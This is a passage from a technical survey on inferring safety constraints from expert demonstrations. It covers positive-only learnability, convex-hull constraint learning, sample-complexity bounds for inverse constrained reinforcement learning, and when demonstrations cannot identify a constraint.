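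The closure is an intersection of safe sets and may not be the safe set of any single candidate. Bounding the unnecessary prohibitions therefore requires the VC dimension of the intersection closure, which is the class enlarged by all intersections of its members. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) restate the main theorem, which dates from the 1980s: a class is learnable from positive examples alone if and only if its intersection closure has finite VC dimension.

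*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier way to find this number. The VC dimension of the intersection closure is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ items such that some candidate permits all of them and, for each item, another candidate forbids that one and permits the rest. A large value makes learning slow because the learner can't tell from seeing some of these items whether another is forbidden, and so has to see them one by one. If nearly all the demonstrations visit the same item and the others share a probability of $2\varepsilon$, that takes a number of demonstrations proportional to $k/\varepsilon$.

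| Safe sets | VC dimension | VC dimension of the intersection closure |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up to a cap | 1 | 1 |
| Boxes in $d$ features | $2d$ | $2d$ |
| Everything outside one rectangle | 4 | infinite |
| Half-planes | 3 | infinite |
| All but one of 81 cells | 1 | 80 |
| All but at most three of 81 cells | 3 | 81 |

"Stay inside this rectangle" and "stay out of this rectangle" are equally easy to learn from labelled data, because swapping the labels turns one into the other without changing the VC dimension. From permitted examples alone, only the first is learnable. The intersection of two overlapping rectangles is another rectangle, so a learner can choose the smallest rectangle that contains every example. A forbidden rectangle can be small enough to cover any one of a million points and miss all the others, so knowing that the others are permitted doesn't show whether that one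 is.

### Boxes, half-spaces and a single forbidden cell

Suppose we summarise each drive by a few features, such as its top speed and hardest braking, and the constraint sets a lower and an upper limit on each feature. The safe set is then a box, and the closure is the smallest box that contains the data.

The number of demonstrations follows from looking at the edges. A box in $d$ features has $2d$ faces. Just inside each face of the true box, mark off a slab that contains a share $\varepsilon/(2d)$ of the expert's behaviour. If every slab contains at least one demonstration, the learned box reaches into all of them and leaves out at most a share $\varepsilon$ of permitted behaviour. A given slab stays empty after $m$ demonstrations with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon m/(2d)}$. By the union bound, all of them contain a demonstration with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

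$$m \ge \frac{2d}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 176 demonstrations for two features and 1,199 for ten. Each drive counts as one demonstration, because successive moments of the same drive are not independent.

Boxes are one of several classes that contain every intersection of their members. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) also lists the subspaces of a linear space and rule sets of the kind Feng and colleagues studied, for which Valiant's algorithm is the closure rule. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that for every such class the closure rule needs only a number of examples proportional to $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is now the VC dimension. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If the class is finite, $\ln|F|$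 can replace $d$. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses the finite version to learn a checker for step-by-step reasoning from correct examples only.

Half-spaces are harder to identify than a speed cap. A limit on a weighted sum of speed and load, with unknown weights, puts a straight boundary across the plane. Half-planes can intersect in any convex polygon, so the closure of a set of demonstrations is their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. Suppose the demonstrations fall at random on a circle. A straight line can separate any point of the circle from any finite number of others, so the hull contains no point of the circle except those already seen. Any point the expert hasn't visited may therefore be forbidden, and every new demonstration falls outside the hull. If the weights are known and only the limit is unknown,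 the problem reduces to learning a speed cap, which is easy.

The third case is the grid with exactly one forbidden cell. Two labelled examples are always enough to distinguish two candidates, and a single forbidden example settles the matter. From permitted visits alone, each of the 80 false candidates survives until the expert enters the cell that it forbids. If visits are uniformly random over the 80 safe cells, the average number needed to see them all is

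$$80\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{80}\right) \approx 397.$$

Allowing 90 per cent of the safe cells takes about 180 visits. The elimination formula also gives a figure in the hundreds, about 590 for 95 per cent confidence, because the separation here is only 1/80. The VC dimension, which is 1, does not reflect this difficulty.

### Recent results on what can be learned

Hanneke and colleagues give the first full account of which classes are learnable in the model from Valiant's 1984 paper. The learner in this model sees permitted examples, may ask whether any particular item is permitted, and must never permit a forbidden one. With $d$ yes/no variables, the number of examples and questions may grow only polynomially in $d$. A class is learnable exactly when, for any set of permitted examples, there is a short series of questions whose answers alone would prove that all the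 examples are permitted. Each question may depend on the earlier answers.

The half-plane is an example of how such a proof works. If the corners of a triangle are all permitted, so is everything inside it. Hanneke and colleagues show that some permitted triangle always encloses all the demonstrations. Half-spaces therefore become learnable when the learner can ask questions.

Other classes still need too much data to learn, including one with VC dimension 1. Each candidate in that class forbids either nothing or exactly one setting of the $d$ variables. With 20 variables there are 1,048,576 settings. Suppose nothing is forbidden and the expert uses all the settings equally often. Each demonstration or answer shows only that one setting is allowed, so a learner that must cover 90 per cent of the expert's behaviour has to check more than 900,000 settings individually.

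Ben-David and colleagues drop the ban on wrongly permitting anything, but require the learned constraint to be a member of the candidate class, which might be necessary if a planner accepts only constraints of a certain form. Suppose each candidate allows a cleaning robot into room 1 only, room 2 only, or rooms 1 and 2 plus one other. After the learner sees the expert in rooms 1 and 2, the cautious answer is "rooms 1 and 2", which isn't a candidate. The learner can instead add a third room chosen at random from a long list. It will probably permit a forbidden room, but it is unlikely to permit any particular one, so the expected error stays small.

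They prove that a class is learnable in this way if and only if it meets two conditions. It must have finite VC dimension, and for any demonstrations there must be a list of consistent candidates, no longer than a fixed limit, in which only a small fraction permit any given doubtful item. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, prove that for one class of VC dimension 2, the standard axioms of mathematics don't settle whether a learner can succeed without random choices. This doesn't affect robots, because the class needs an enormous uncountable domain. For countable domains, they give conditions that decide every case.

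Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, restore learnability for every class of finite VC dimension by restricting the distribution of behaviour. The learner receives unlabelled samples from a reference distribution $D$ as well as the permitted examples. If $D^*$ is the distribution on which its errors count, every set of behaviours $S$ must satisfy

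$$D^*(S) \le \frac{1}{\sigma}\,D(S)^{1/q}$$

for known constants $\sigma \le 1$ and $q \ge 1$. With $q = 1$, this means that no kind of behaviour is more than $1/\sigma$ times as common in $D^*$ as in the reference. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner then needs $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/(\varepsilon\sigma)^{2q}$ samples of each kind.

The algorithm searches for a candidate that permits nearly all the demonstrations and as few of the reference samples as possible. A single search can go wrong because the reference may include behaviour that never occurs in $D^*$. The algorithm therefore runs about $1/\varepsilon$ searches, each concentrating on the region where the last one was unreliable. The constraint it outputs permits only behaviour that every candidate it found permits.

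This guarantee limits only the average error, so it is weaker than a guarantee of safety. Suppose the reference distribution is uniform over the grid with one forbidden cell. If the agent's future visits are also uniform, $\sigma$ is 1, and a learner that permits all 81 cells is wrong on one visit in 81, well within an allowance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If half the visits would be to the forbidden cell, because the reward is there, $\sigma$ falls to 2/81 and the factor $1/(\varepsilon\sigma)^2$ rises from 100 to about 164,000.

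### The convex hull of demonstrated behaviour

With soft constraints, each cost restricts occupancy measures to a half-space, so several costs together define a convex region with flat sides. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies the closure rule to such regions. It describes each demonstrated policy by its expected discounted feature totals and assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of those features. Its method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), treats the convex hull of the demonstrated totals as the safe set.

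Any policy in the hull has the same totals as some mixture of safe policies, so it is safe too. The argument doesn't depend on the experts' rewards, the number of constraints or how good the experts were at their tasks. Lindner and colleagues also prove that the hull can't be any larger without losing the guarantee. For every policy outside it, there are rewards and costs under which all the experts behaved optimally and that policy is unsafe.

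Since half-spaces aren't learnable from positive examples in general, the method needs further assumptions to guarantee good performance as well as safety. Lindner and colleagues assume that the experts are optimal, that their rewards are also weighted sums of the features, and that future rewards come from the same distribution. An optimal expert can then always be found at a corner of the true safe set. With $v$ corners, the chance that a new task needs a corner the learner hasn't seen is at most $\delta$ after about

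$$\frac{v}{\delta}\ln\frac{v}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. Corners that are rarely optimal don't matter much, and the others soon appear. But $v$ can be of order $n^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ for $n$ constraints and $d$ features. With ten constraints and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 15,000 demonstrations for four features and 29 million for ten. Their bound for experts who only tend towards high reward is looser still, and it gets worse as the experts get better, so it is a poor guide to how many demonstrations are needed in practice.

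At a simulated road junction, about 200 demonstrations were enough for CoCoRL to achieve high reward. The experts took different routes and had different driving styles, but they all obeyed the same constraints. Every policy that CoCoRL found inside the hull was safe, whereas policies based on inferred rewards often broke speed limits or followed other cars too closely. When the hull was small, the search sometimes found no policy in it, and the car defaulted to standing still before the junction.

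That fallback illustrates the main objection to the method, that it is too conservative on new tasks. On the 9-by-9 grid, if the features record visits to each cell and every demonstration is the same walk along the bottom row, the hull contains only that walk, so the agent can't reach a goal in the top row. Even with varied demonstrations, a reward that is a weighted sum of the features always has its maximum over the hull at a corner, and each corner is a demonstrated policy. In a familiar environment, the agent can do no better than repeat the demonstration that best suits the new task. An idealised imitator that did exactly this matched CoCoRL in the grid experiments until Lindner and colleagues removed the random slips that had disturbed one move in five. The imitator's policies then became unsafe, while CoCoRL's remained safe.

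Coarser features make the hull less restrictive. If the features record which road a car takes, no mixture of left and right turns goes straight, so going straight is outside the hull. It may be well inside if the features record only speed and distance from other cars. The features must still capture everything the constraint depends on, or the guarantee fails. The hull is already as large as it can safely be, so a cleverer rule applied to the same information can't safely allow more.

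### Forbidden examples from a known reward

Knowing the rewards gives the learner further information. The proof that the hull can't be larger works by choosing rewards that explain the experts' behaviour, and a learner that knows the rewards can rule out most of those choices. As in the earlier elimination argument, every higher-reward trajectory that an optimal expert passes up is then an example of a forbidden trajectory. If the expert is imperfect, passing up such a trajectory only shifts the likelihoods of the candidate constraints.

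*DEMONSTRATE* (2025) applies Chou and colleagues' idea to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. It simulates random control inputs and keeps every trajectory that does the task at a lower cost than the demonstration. Such examples don't show which part of a trajectory is forbidden, but they can greatly narrow classes that permitted examples alone barely narrow. On the grid with one forbidden cell, a single detour that skips only that cell is as informative as about 400 random visits.

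How much demonstrations reveal about a constraint depends on where the experts go. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) compares random demonstrations with ones chosen to be informative, for a U-shaped forbidden region. Many of the random demonstrations never came near the region, so there were few trajectories better than the demonstrated ones to sample, and the learner identified what was forbidden more slowly. Similarly, if a driver known to be in a hurry holds exactly 100 km/h on an empty road, one trip reveals the speed limit, whereas a trip in traffic at 60 shows only that 60 is allowed.

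## How many samples are needed when any state and action might be forbidden?

When the reward is known, behaviour that the expert passed up is evidence about the constraints, but only if the learner can work out how much reward that behaviour would have earned. This is easy to calculate on a grid with a complete map. In an unfamiliar environment, the learner must first find out where each action leads. If any action in any state might be forbidden, it has to try them all, so the number of samples grows with the number of state-action pairs, which is $S \cdot A$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions. The 9-by-9 grid has 648 pairs, because the agent can try to move in eight directions from each of the 81 cells.

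### Which costs are feasible

One expert can't settle the costs of 648 pairs, so Yue and colleagues estimate the whole set of feasible costs, the minimal explanations of the expert's policy. The exact conditions compare the expert's policy with a single deviation: in state $s$, take action $a$, then go back to the expert's policy. Let $A^r(s,a)$ be the extra total reward from this deviation, or its reward advantage. Let $Q^c(s,a)$ be the expected total cost of deviating and $V^c(s)$ the expected total cost of not deviating. All totals are discounted. In these terms, the three conditions for a feasible cost are:

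| What the expert does in state $s$ | Condition on the cost |
|---|---|
| Takes action $a$ | $Q^c(s,a) = V^c(s)$ |
| Avoids $a$, although $A^r(s,a) > 0$ | $Q^c(s,a) > V^c(s)$ |
| Avoids $a$, and $A^r(s,a) \le 0$ | $Q^c(s,a) \le V^c(s)$ |

Under a hard constraint, the expert never incurs any cost, so $V^c$ is zero everywhere. If the expert avoids an action that would earn more than the one it takes, the avoided action must lead to some cost. Other avoided actions may or may not be forbidden, and the learner assumes they aren't, to forbid as little as possible.

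Soft constraints need a further argument. If an optimal expert avoids an action that would earn more, its expected cost must equal the threshold $b$. Otherwise, it could take that action with a small probability and earn more while staying within the threshold. Any deviation with a higher expected cost therefore breaks the constraint. Yue and colleagues also assume that an expert under a soft constraint never chooses at random. If it did, the learner would know only the average cost of the actions it mixes, and some might cost more than others.

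On the grid, suppose the middle cell of the bottom row is forbidden, the reward is minus the distance travelled, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Five moves enter that cell, but only the one from the cell on its left is tempting to an expert heading for the bottom-right corner. That move has an advantage of about 0.69. Every feasible cost penalises it and is zero on the other four. If the reward were 1 for reaching the goal and 0 elsewhere, as in Yue and colleagues' tests, only the number of steps would matter. The diagonal detour and the straight path both take eight steps, so no move into the forbidden cell would be tempting and the feasible costs would forbid nothing.

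The learner works with estimates, so its feasible set $\hat{\mathcal C}$ will differ from the true one, $\mathcal C$. The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart they are:

$$d_H(\mathcal C,\hat{\mathcal C}) = \max\Big\{\sup_{c\in\mathcal C}\,\inf_{\hat c\in\hat{\mathcal C}} d(c,\hat c),\;\; \sup_{\hat c\in\hat{\mathcal C}}\,\inf_{c\in\mathcal C} d(c,\hat c)\Big\}.$$

This is the largest distance from a cost in either set to the nearest cost in the other, so a small value meets both accuracy conditions given earlier.

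### Sampling every pair equally

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a learner that can query a simulator with any state and action. Each query counts as one sample and returns a next state, along with the action the expert would choose in the queried state. A demonstration reveals much less, because a walk along the bottom row doesn't show what the expert would do in the top row. The learner queries every state-action pair equally often until its estimates are accurate enough.

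The comparison covers two things that such a learner could estimate. One is the cost. The other is a reward correction, a term added to the known reward so that the expert's policy becomes optimal without any constraint. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the numbers of samples that suffice are

$$n_{\text{correction}} = \frac{4\gamma^2R^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{cost}} = \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

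Here $R$ is the largest possible reward per step and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in an expected total. The quantity $\sigma$ is of order

$$C\left(\frac{(3+\gamma)R}{A_{\min}} + 1-\gamma\right),$$

where $C$ is the largest possible cost per step and $A_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest non-zero reward advantage. A constraint is therefore harder to learn if breaking it would gain the expert very little.

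The sixth power in the cost bound comes from the way an estimation error grows through the calculation. After $N$ calls to a state-action pair, the learner has an estimate of where the action leads. Future rewards total at most $R/(1-\gamma)$, so by Hoeffding's inequality the estimated value of the next state is off by about $R/((1-\gamma)\sqrt N)$. An advantage compares two futures, and this kind of error can recur at every step. Discounting makes a future effectively $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps long, so the error in the advantage may reach the order of $R/((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt N)$.

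Next, the learner turns advantages into costs. Every feasible cost has the form

$$c(s,a) = \zeta(s,a)\,A^r(s,a) + V^c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^c(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\zeta$ is a multiplier between 0 and $C/A_{\min}$. The multiplier scales up the error in the advantage, which is how $A_{\min}$ enters the bound. Finally, errors in the cost of each step add up over a future, which contributes another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The error in an expected total cost is then proportional to $1/((1-\gamma)^3\sqrt N)$. Setting it to $\varepsilon$ gives an $N$ proportional to $1/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2)$, and all $S \cdot A$ pairs need that many calls.

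Learning a correction avoids one of these steps. The learner doesn't need to know whether an avoided action would have earned more, only that it earns no more once the correction is in force. For any correction that works in the true environment, another works in the estimated environment and differs from it only by the error in the value of the next state. That error is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Adding it up over future steps gives $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, and squaring the result gives $1/(1-\gamma)^4$. The extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the cost bound therefore comes from estimating the reward advantages.

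For the grid with 648 pairs, suppose $R$, $C$ and $A_{\min}$ are all 1, so $\sigma$ is 4. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of the largest possible total cost.

| $\gamma$ | $\varepsilon$ | Samples for a correction | Samples for a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 21 million | 8.4 billion |
| 0.99 | 10 | 2.5 billion | 100 trillion |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the extra factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 100, and the constants in the two bounds account for the remaining factor of 4. If the smallest advantage were 0.1 instead of 1, the cost bound would rise from 8.4 billion to about 800 billion.

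These are worst-case figures for environments where chance plays a large part. If every move on the grid succeeds, the expert never acts at random, and the learner knows both of these facts, then one call per state-action pair is enough, for a total of 648 calls.

A learner facing a hard constraint may also need only the list of actions that the feasible costs forbid, rather than the full set of costs. That list depends only on which advantages are positive, and the learner can determine this by estimating every advantage to within half of $A_{\min}$. By the same reasoning as above, this takes about 320 million calls at $\gamma = 0.9$ with $A_{\min} = 1$. The number of calls no longer depends on $\varepsilon$, and the power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ drops back to four, but the learner has to know roughly how small $A_{\min}$ is.

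The bounds for soft constraints and for corrections may be too optimistic. The proofs apply Hoeffding's inequality to one function of expected future costs or rewards at a time, but the Hausdorff distance involves every feasible solution at once. A covering argument that accounts for all of them would add a factor of about $S$ to the bounds. Hard constraints avoid this problem because the expert's expected cost is zero under every feasible cost.

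No one seems to have proved a lower bound on the number of samples any method needs to learn a constraint, and Yue and colleagues leave this to future work. For rewards, *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* recounts that Metelli and colleagues proved a lower bound in 2023 on the number of simulator calls needed to estimate the feasible set, and that their algorithm US-IRL matches it.

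Corrections take fewer samples to learn but transfer less safely to new environments, because a correction is a fixed penalty that a larger reward can outweigh. In one example from Yue and colleagues, a penalty of 3 keeps the agent out of a forbidden cell when the goal is worth 10 but not when it is worth 20. In their tests on four grids, the corrections converged faster in the original environments but led to unsafe policies once the rewards were 2 to 15 times as large and random moves twice as common, while the learned costs still produced safe policies.

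### The link with the number of candidates

Each pair can be either forbidden or allowed, so there are $2^{SA}$ possible sets of forbidden pairs, or about $10^{195}$ on the grid. The natural logarithm of that number is $S A \ln 2$, which is only 449 on the grid. If the number of samples grows in proportion to $S \cdot A$, it therefore grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates, just as for finite lists. The same holds if each pair has its own numerical cost, because the covering number is then also a fixed number raised to the power $S \cdot A$.

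The reason is different, though. In the elimination formula, the logarithm comes from a union bound over the candidates. A learner that estimates the feasible set never compares candidates. Its sample count depends on $S \cdot A$ because the learner has to find out where each action leads. If it knew that exactly one of the 648 pairs was forbidden, the logarithm of the class size would fall from 449 to 6.5, but the learner would still not know the effect of any action. A learner that already knows where every action leads needs samples only to learn the expert's policy, even if every set of pairs is a candidate.

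The length of the task can matter more than the number of pairs. Doubling each side of the grid quadruples the number of pairs and therefore the bound. But it also makes paths about twice as long, and doubling $1/(1-\gamma)$ to match multiplies the cost bound by more than 60 for the same $\varepsilon$.

### Choosing where to sample

A robot usually can't start from an arbitrary state. It has to travel there, and it may waste most of its samples on the way. Yue and colleagues propose two algorithms for a learner that starts from a given state and explores by acting. Each step counts as one sample and also reveals the expert's choice in that state, so the learner still needs access to the expert's policy, not just recordings of the expert's behavior.

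The simpler algorithm, Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction (BEAR), keeps an upper limit on the error in each state-action pair's estimated cost. This limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of visits to the pair. In each round, BEAR replaces the reward with this limit and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximizes the total, so the policy tends to visit the pairs with the most uncertain costs. BEAR follows the policy for a few episodes, updates the limits, and stops once the largest limit, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most $\varepsilon$.

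BEAR's bound is of the same order as the one for uniform sampling, $\gamma^2\sigma^2SA/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2)$, even though BEAR has no simulator. But the proof adds up the visits that each state-action pair needs and seems to leave out the samples needed to reach it. If only one attempt in a hundred reaches a pair, ten visits to it take about a thousand attempts.

The other algorithm, Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration (PCSE), avoids sampling behaviour that is very unlikely to be optimal. It also explores uncertain state-action pairs, but considers only policies that meet two conditions. Their estimated cost must be close to the lowest achievable, with a margin for the threshold and the current error. Their estimated reward must also be high compared with that of the best permitted policy, because forbidden actions matter only where they would earn more. Both conditions tighten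 as the estimates improve. PCSE searches over the occupancy measures of these policies, which turns the choice of policy into a linear program. Yue and colleagues prove that the true optimal policy remains among those considered.

In the worst case PCSE needs as many samples as BEAR. Otherwise, its bound is BEAR's multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{(1-\gamma)(6\varepsilon' + b)}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the accuracy after the second-to-last round and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in expected cost between the best action and a worse one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a hard constraint and a gap of 1, the multiplier is 0.36 if $\varepsilon'$ is 1 and 0.0036 if it is 0.1. The advantage over BEAR thus grows as the learner aims for more accuracy. It disappears if the rounds are very long, because the algorithm then moves towards sampling every pair equally.

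Yue and colleagues compared both algorithms with four standard ways of exploring, including acting at random and favouring actions whose value might still turn out to be high. They used 7-by-7 grids with eight actions, which have 392 state-action pairs. One move in twenty failed and sent the agent in a random direction. Over five runs, all six methods eventually produced policies about as good as the expert's, and PCSE did so with the fewest samples. In a later summary, they report that PCSE outperformed six other methods at recovering the true constraints.

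PCSE also inferred constraints in a maze where a ball can occupy any position. Exact positions almost never recur there, so the algorithm estimates how densely the ball has covered each area instead of counting visits. The bounds, however, apply only when there are finitely many states and actions.

A learner with only recordings can't find out what the expert would do in states that no recording reaches. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* describes one response from work on rewards, which is to estimate a subset and a superset of the feasible set instead of the set itself. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) cites an upper bound for learning rewards from recordings, of order $H^4S^2C^*/\varepsilon^2$ for episodes of $H$ steps. The coefficient $C^*$ grows as the recordings cover less of the behaviour that matters. If they miss some of it entirely, more recordings of the same kind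 won't help, and the learner needs experts with different tasks.

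## When can no number of demonstrations tell two candidates apart?

Two constraints are observationally equivalent for a set of tasks if an expert would behave the same way under either on every task in the set. Each demonstration is then equally likely under both, so a learner that initially assigns one constraint twice the probability of the other will still do so after a million demonstrations. The elimination formula divides by the separation between the two constraints, which is zero here, so it gives no finite number of demonstrations.

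When the learner knows the reward, two constraints are equivalent only if the expert has no use for the states where they differ under either constraint. Kim and colleagues give the example of two constraints that differ only on states the expert never visits, but that isn't always enough. "The middle cell of the bottom row is forbidden" and "nothing is forbidden" differ only on a cell that the expert avoids, yet the learner can tell them apart by the expert's detour.

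### Larger classes contain more equivalents

In the earlier example where each task crossed the 9-by-9 grid from left to right, 132 demonstrations were enough to find the forbidden cell. Suppose the candidates are sets of state-action pairs instead of sets of cells, so that a constraint can forbid a particular move from a particular cell. An expert on a shortest path across the grid never moves straight up, straight down or in any of the three leftward directions. Five of the eight moves in each of the 80 permitted cells therefore never appear, and banning any combination of these 400 moves would leave the demonstrations unchanged. The true constraint now has at least $2^{400}$ equivalents, counting itself.

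Kim and colleagues' Lemma 3.3 still gives a finite number of tasks for this class, about 91,000 for an accuracy of $T/10$. But that is the number needed to estimate the average gap between the learner's cost and the expert's, which is exactly zero for every constraint equivalent to the true one. More tasks improve the estimates but can't distinguish between these constraints. Demonstrations can identify the right group of equivalent candidates, and the earlier bounds are best read as bounds on finding that group. If the members of the group are equally probable initially, the best guess among them is right with probability $2^{-400}$.

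### Forbidding everything unseen

When the experts are optimal, the true constraint always has an equivalent that also forbids everything they never do on the observed tasks. They behave the same under both, because the extra prohibitions remove only paths they didn't choose. Scobee and Sastry showed that maximum likelihood selects this stricter constraint when every set of state-action pairs is a candidate. Yue and colleagues' minimal explanations are the equivalent constraints that forbid as little as possible. For example, if the experts walk straight along the bottom row and only cells can be forbidden, the maximum-likelihood constraint forbids the other 72 cells and the minimal explanation forbids none.

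Scobee and Sastry's model assumes that the expert sometimes strays from the best path, so the learner treats a lack of straying as evidence of a prohibition. If the expert always takes the best path, each further demonstration makes the learner more confident in a false conclusion.

If the expert strays as the model assumes, enough data solves the problem. Every trajectory that the true constraint permits then has a positive probability, so it eventually appears in the demonstrations. Two constraints are equivalent for such an expert only if they permit the same trajectories. An imperfect expert can therefore make a constraint identifiable when a perfect one would not.

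Kim and colleagues describe the same tendency in their own method, which alternates between choosing a constraint and training policies against it. Training commonly includes a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation, which makes the policy visit every reachable state at least occasionally. The best response to such a policy is a constraint that forbids every state the expert didn't visit. Kim and colleagues expect this constraint to do badly on a new task, because it bans all the behaviour the expert had no reason to show.

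The opposite error is to miss a real prohibition, as Scobee and Sastry's algorithm did with the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. On an otherwise unrestricted grid, the shortest path from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right one that includes such a move is $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83, longer than the straight path. The full version of their model multiplies the reward by a parameter $\beta$, which measures how closely the expert sticks to good paths. A path of that length is $e^{-2.83\beta}$ times as probable as the straight one, which is about 6 per cent for $\beta = 1$ and less than one in a million for $\beta = 5$. The number of demonstrations needed to detect the ban grows exponentially with $\beta$, and a perfect expert would behave the same with or without the ban. Missing it does no harm on this task, but it would matter to an agent that had to go from the bottom-right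 corner to the top-left one.

### What cheaper paths reveal

Chou and colleagues analyse how much of a forbidden set a learner can recover from safe, optimal demonstrations. As before, the evidence comes from paths the experts could have taken that score better on the experts' objective than the demonstrations do. Each of these paths must break the constraint somewhere.

This kind of evidence can be vague. If the straight path along the bottom row breaks the constraint, at least one of the seven cells between its ends is forbidden. This rules out only the sets that permit all seven, or 1 in 128 of the $2^{81}$ possible sets. A lower-cost path that differs from the demonstration at a single point is much more informative. Its other points are known to be safe, so the new point must be forbidden, which rules out half the sets. Chou and colleagues therefore vary short sections of each demonstration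 and keep the rest fixed.

Their Theorem 1 limits what a learner can prove from even unlimited evidence of this kind. Suppose the system moves a distance of at most $\Delta x$ in one time step. To prove that a particular state is forbidden, the learner needs a path that does better on the task's objective than the demonstrated one, and on which that state is the only one that could be forbidden. The state just before it must then be safe, and it is at most $\Delta x$ away. So the learner can prove a state forbidden only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the forbidden set. If a robot moves at most half a metre per step and the forbidden area is a circle with a radius of 2 metres, the learner cannot prove that any state in the inner 56 per cent of the area is forbidden. With steps of at most 10 centimetres, the figure is 90 per cent. In continuous time, the learner can prove only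 that states on the edge itself are forbidden.

The theorem applies when any set of states might be forbidden. If the candidates were all discs, three points on the edge would determine the disc, including its interior. Whether the interior can be identified therefore depends on how large the set of candidates is.

Whether demonstrations can tell two candidates apart also depends on what the expert minimises. No path is shorter than a straight line, so the straight parts of a route reveal nothing about the constraint if the expert minimises length. In one of Chou and colleagues' tests, their method could not prove that the parts of the forbidden set next to its long straight edges were forbidden, because no shorter path enters those parts at only one point.

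They also counted the surviving candidates on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area. Before any demonstrations, there were $2^{25}$ candidates, or about 34 million.

| Demonstrations | Candidates left, using visited cells only | Candidates left, using cheaper paths as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The four demonstrations together visit 17 cells. Six of the other eight must be forbidden, because otherwise paths through them would have been better than the demonstrated ones. At least one of the last two cells must also be forbidden, but the demonstrations don't show whether it is the first, the second or both. No task on this grid has a better path that passes through just one of these two cells, so the three remaining candidates are equivalent for every task.

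Imperfect experts weaken this evidence. The shortest detour round the middle of the bottom row is 10.4 per cent longer than the straight path. If the learner knows only that each demonstration is at most 11 per cent longer than the best permitted path, the straight path might be permitted, and a thousand identical detours would not rule that out. If the limit is 10 per cent, a single detour still proves that something on the straight path is forbidden. Chou and colleagues instead assign doubtful paths a probability of being forbidden, but this gives up the guarantee.

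### A geometric condition for soft constraints

For costs with a threshold, Kim and colleagues propose a condition under which the experts determine the cost function. An expert saturates a constraint if it uses up the whole threshold, because going further would earn more reward. With a threshold of zero, the occupancy measure $\rho_i$ of each saturating expert satisfies

$$\langle \rho_i, c^*\rangle = \sum_{s,a}\rho_i(s,a)\,c^*(s,a) = 0,$$

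where $c^*$ is the true cost. The difference between any two of these occupancy measures is therefore orthogonal to $c^*$.

Fixing a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions takes $d$ independent points. An occupancy measure has $S \cdot A$ coordinates, so Lemma 3.2 requires $S \cdot A$ distinct optimal experts. No expert may be a mixture of the others, and each must lie in the interior of the set of possible occupancy measures, so it spends some time on every state-action pair. By the lemma, $c^*$ is then, up to scaling, the only non-zero vector orthogonal to all the differences between the experts' occupancy measures.

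This conclusion is wrong as it stands. Every occupancy measure sums to 1, so the coordinates of any difference sum to 0. The all-ones vector is therefore also orthogonal to every difference. It can't be a multiple of $c^*$, because its product with an occupancy measure is 1 instead of 0.

For example, suppose a machine has one state and three settings: heating costs 1, idling costs 0 and cooling costs $-1$. The average cost must not exceed zero, so a saturating expert heats as often as it cools. Two such experts might divide their time as $(0.2, 0.6, 0.2)$ and $(0.3, 0.4, 0.3)$. The difference, $(0.1, -0.2, 0.1)$, is orthogonal to the true cost $(1, 0, -1)$ and to $(1, 1, 1)$, and so to every linear combination of the two. The third expert that the lemma requires doesn't exist, because all the saturating occupancy measures lie on one line, and of any three points on a line, one is a mixture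 of the other two.

Knowing the threshold can supply the missing equation. If the learner knows the threshold is zero, it can require $\langle\rho_i, c\rangle = 0$ for each expert, instead of only comparing experts with one another. This excludes $(1, 1, 1)$, and the two experts then determine the machine's cost up to scaling.

With more than one state, a known threshold is not enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the related problem of learning a reward when the constraints are known. They use the fact that occupancy measures must satisfy one flow equation per state, which balances the time spent in the state against the ways of getting there. As a result, every vector of the form

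$$u(s,a) = \eta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(s')]$$

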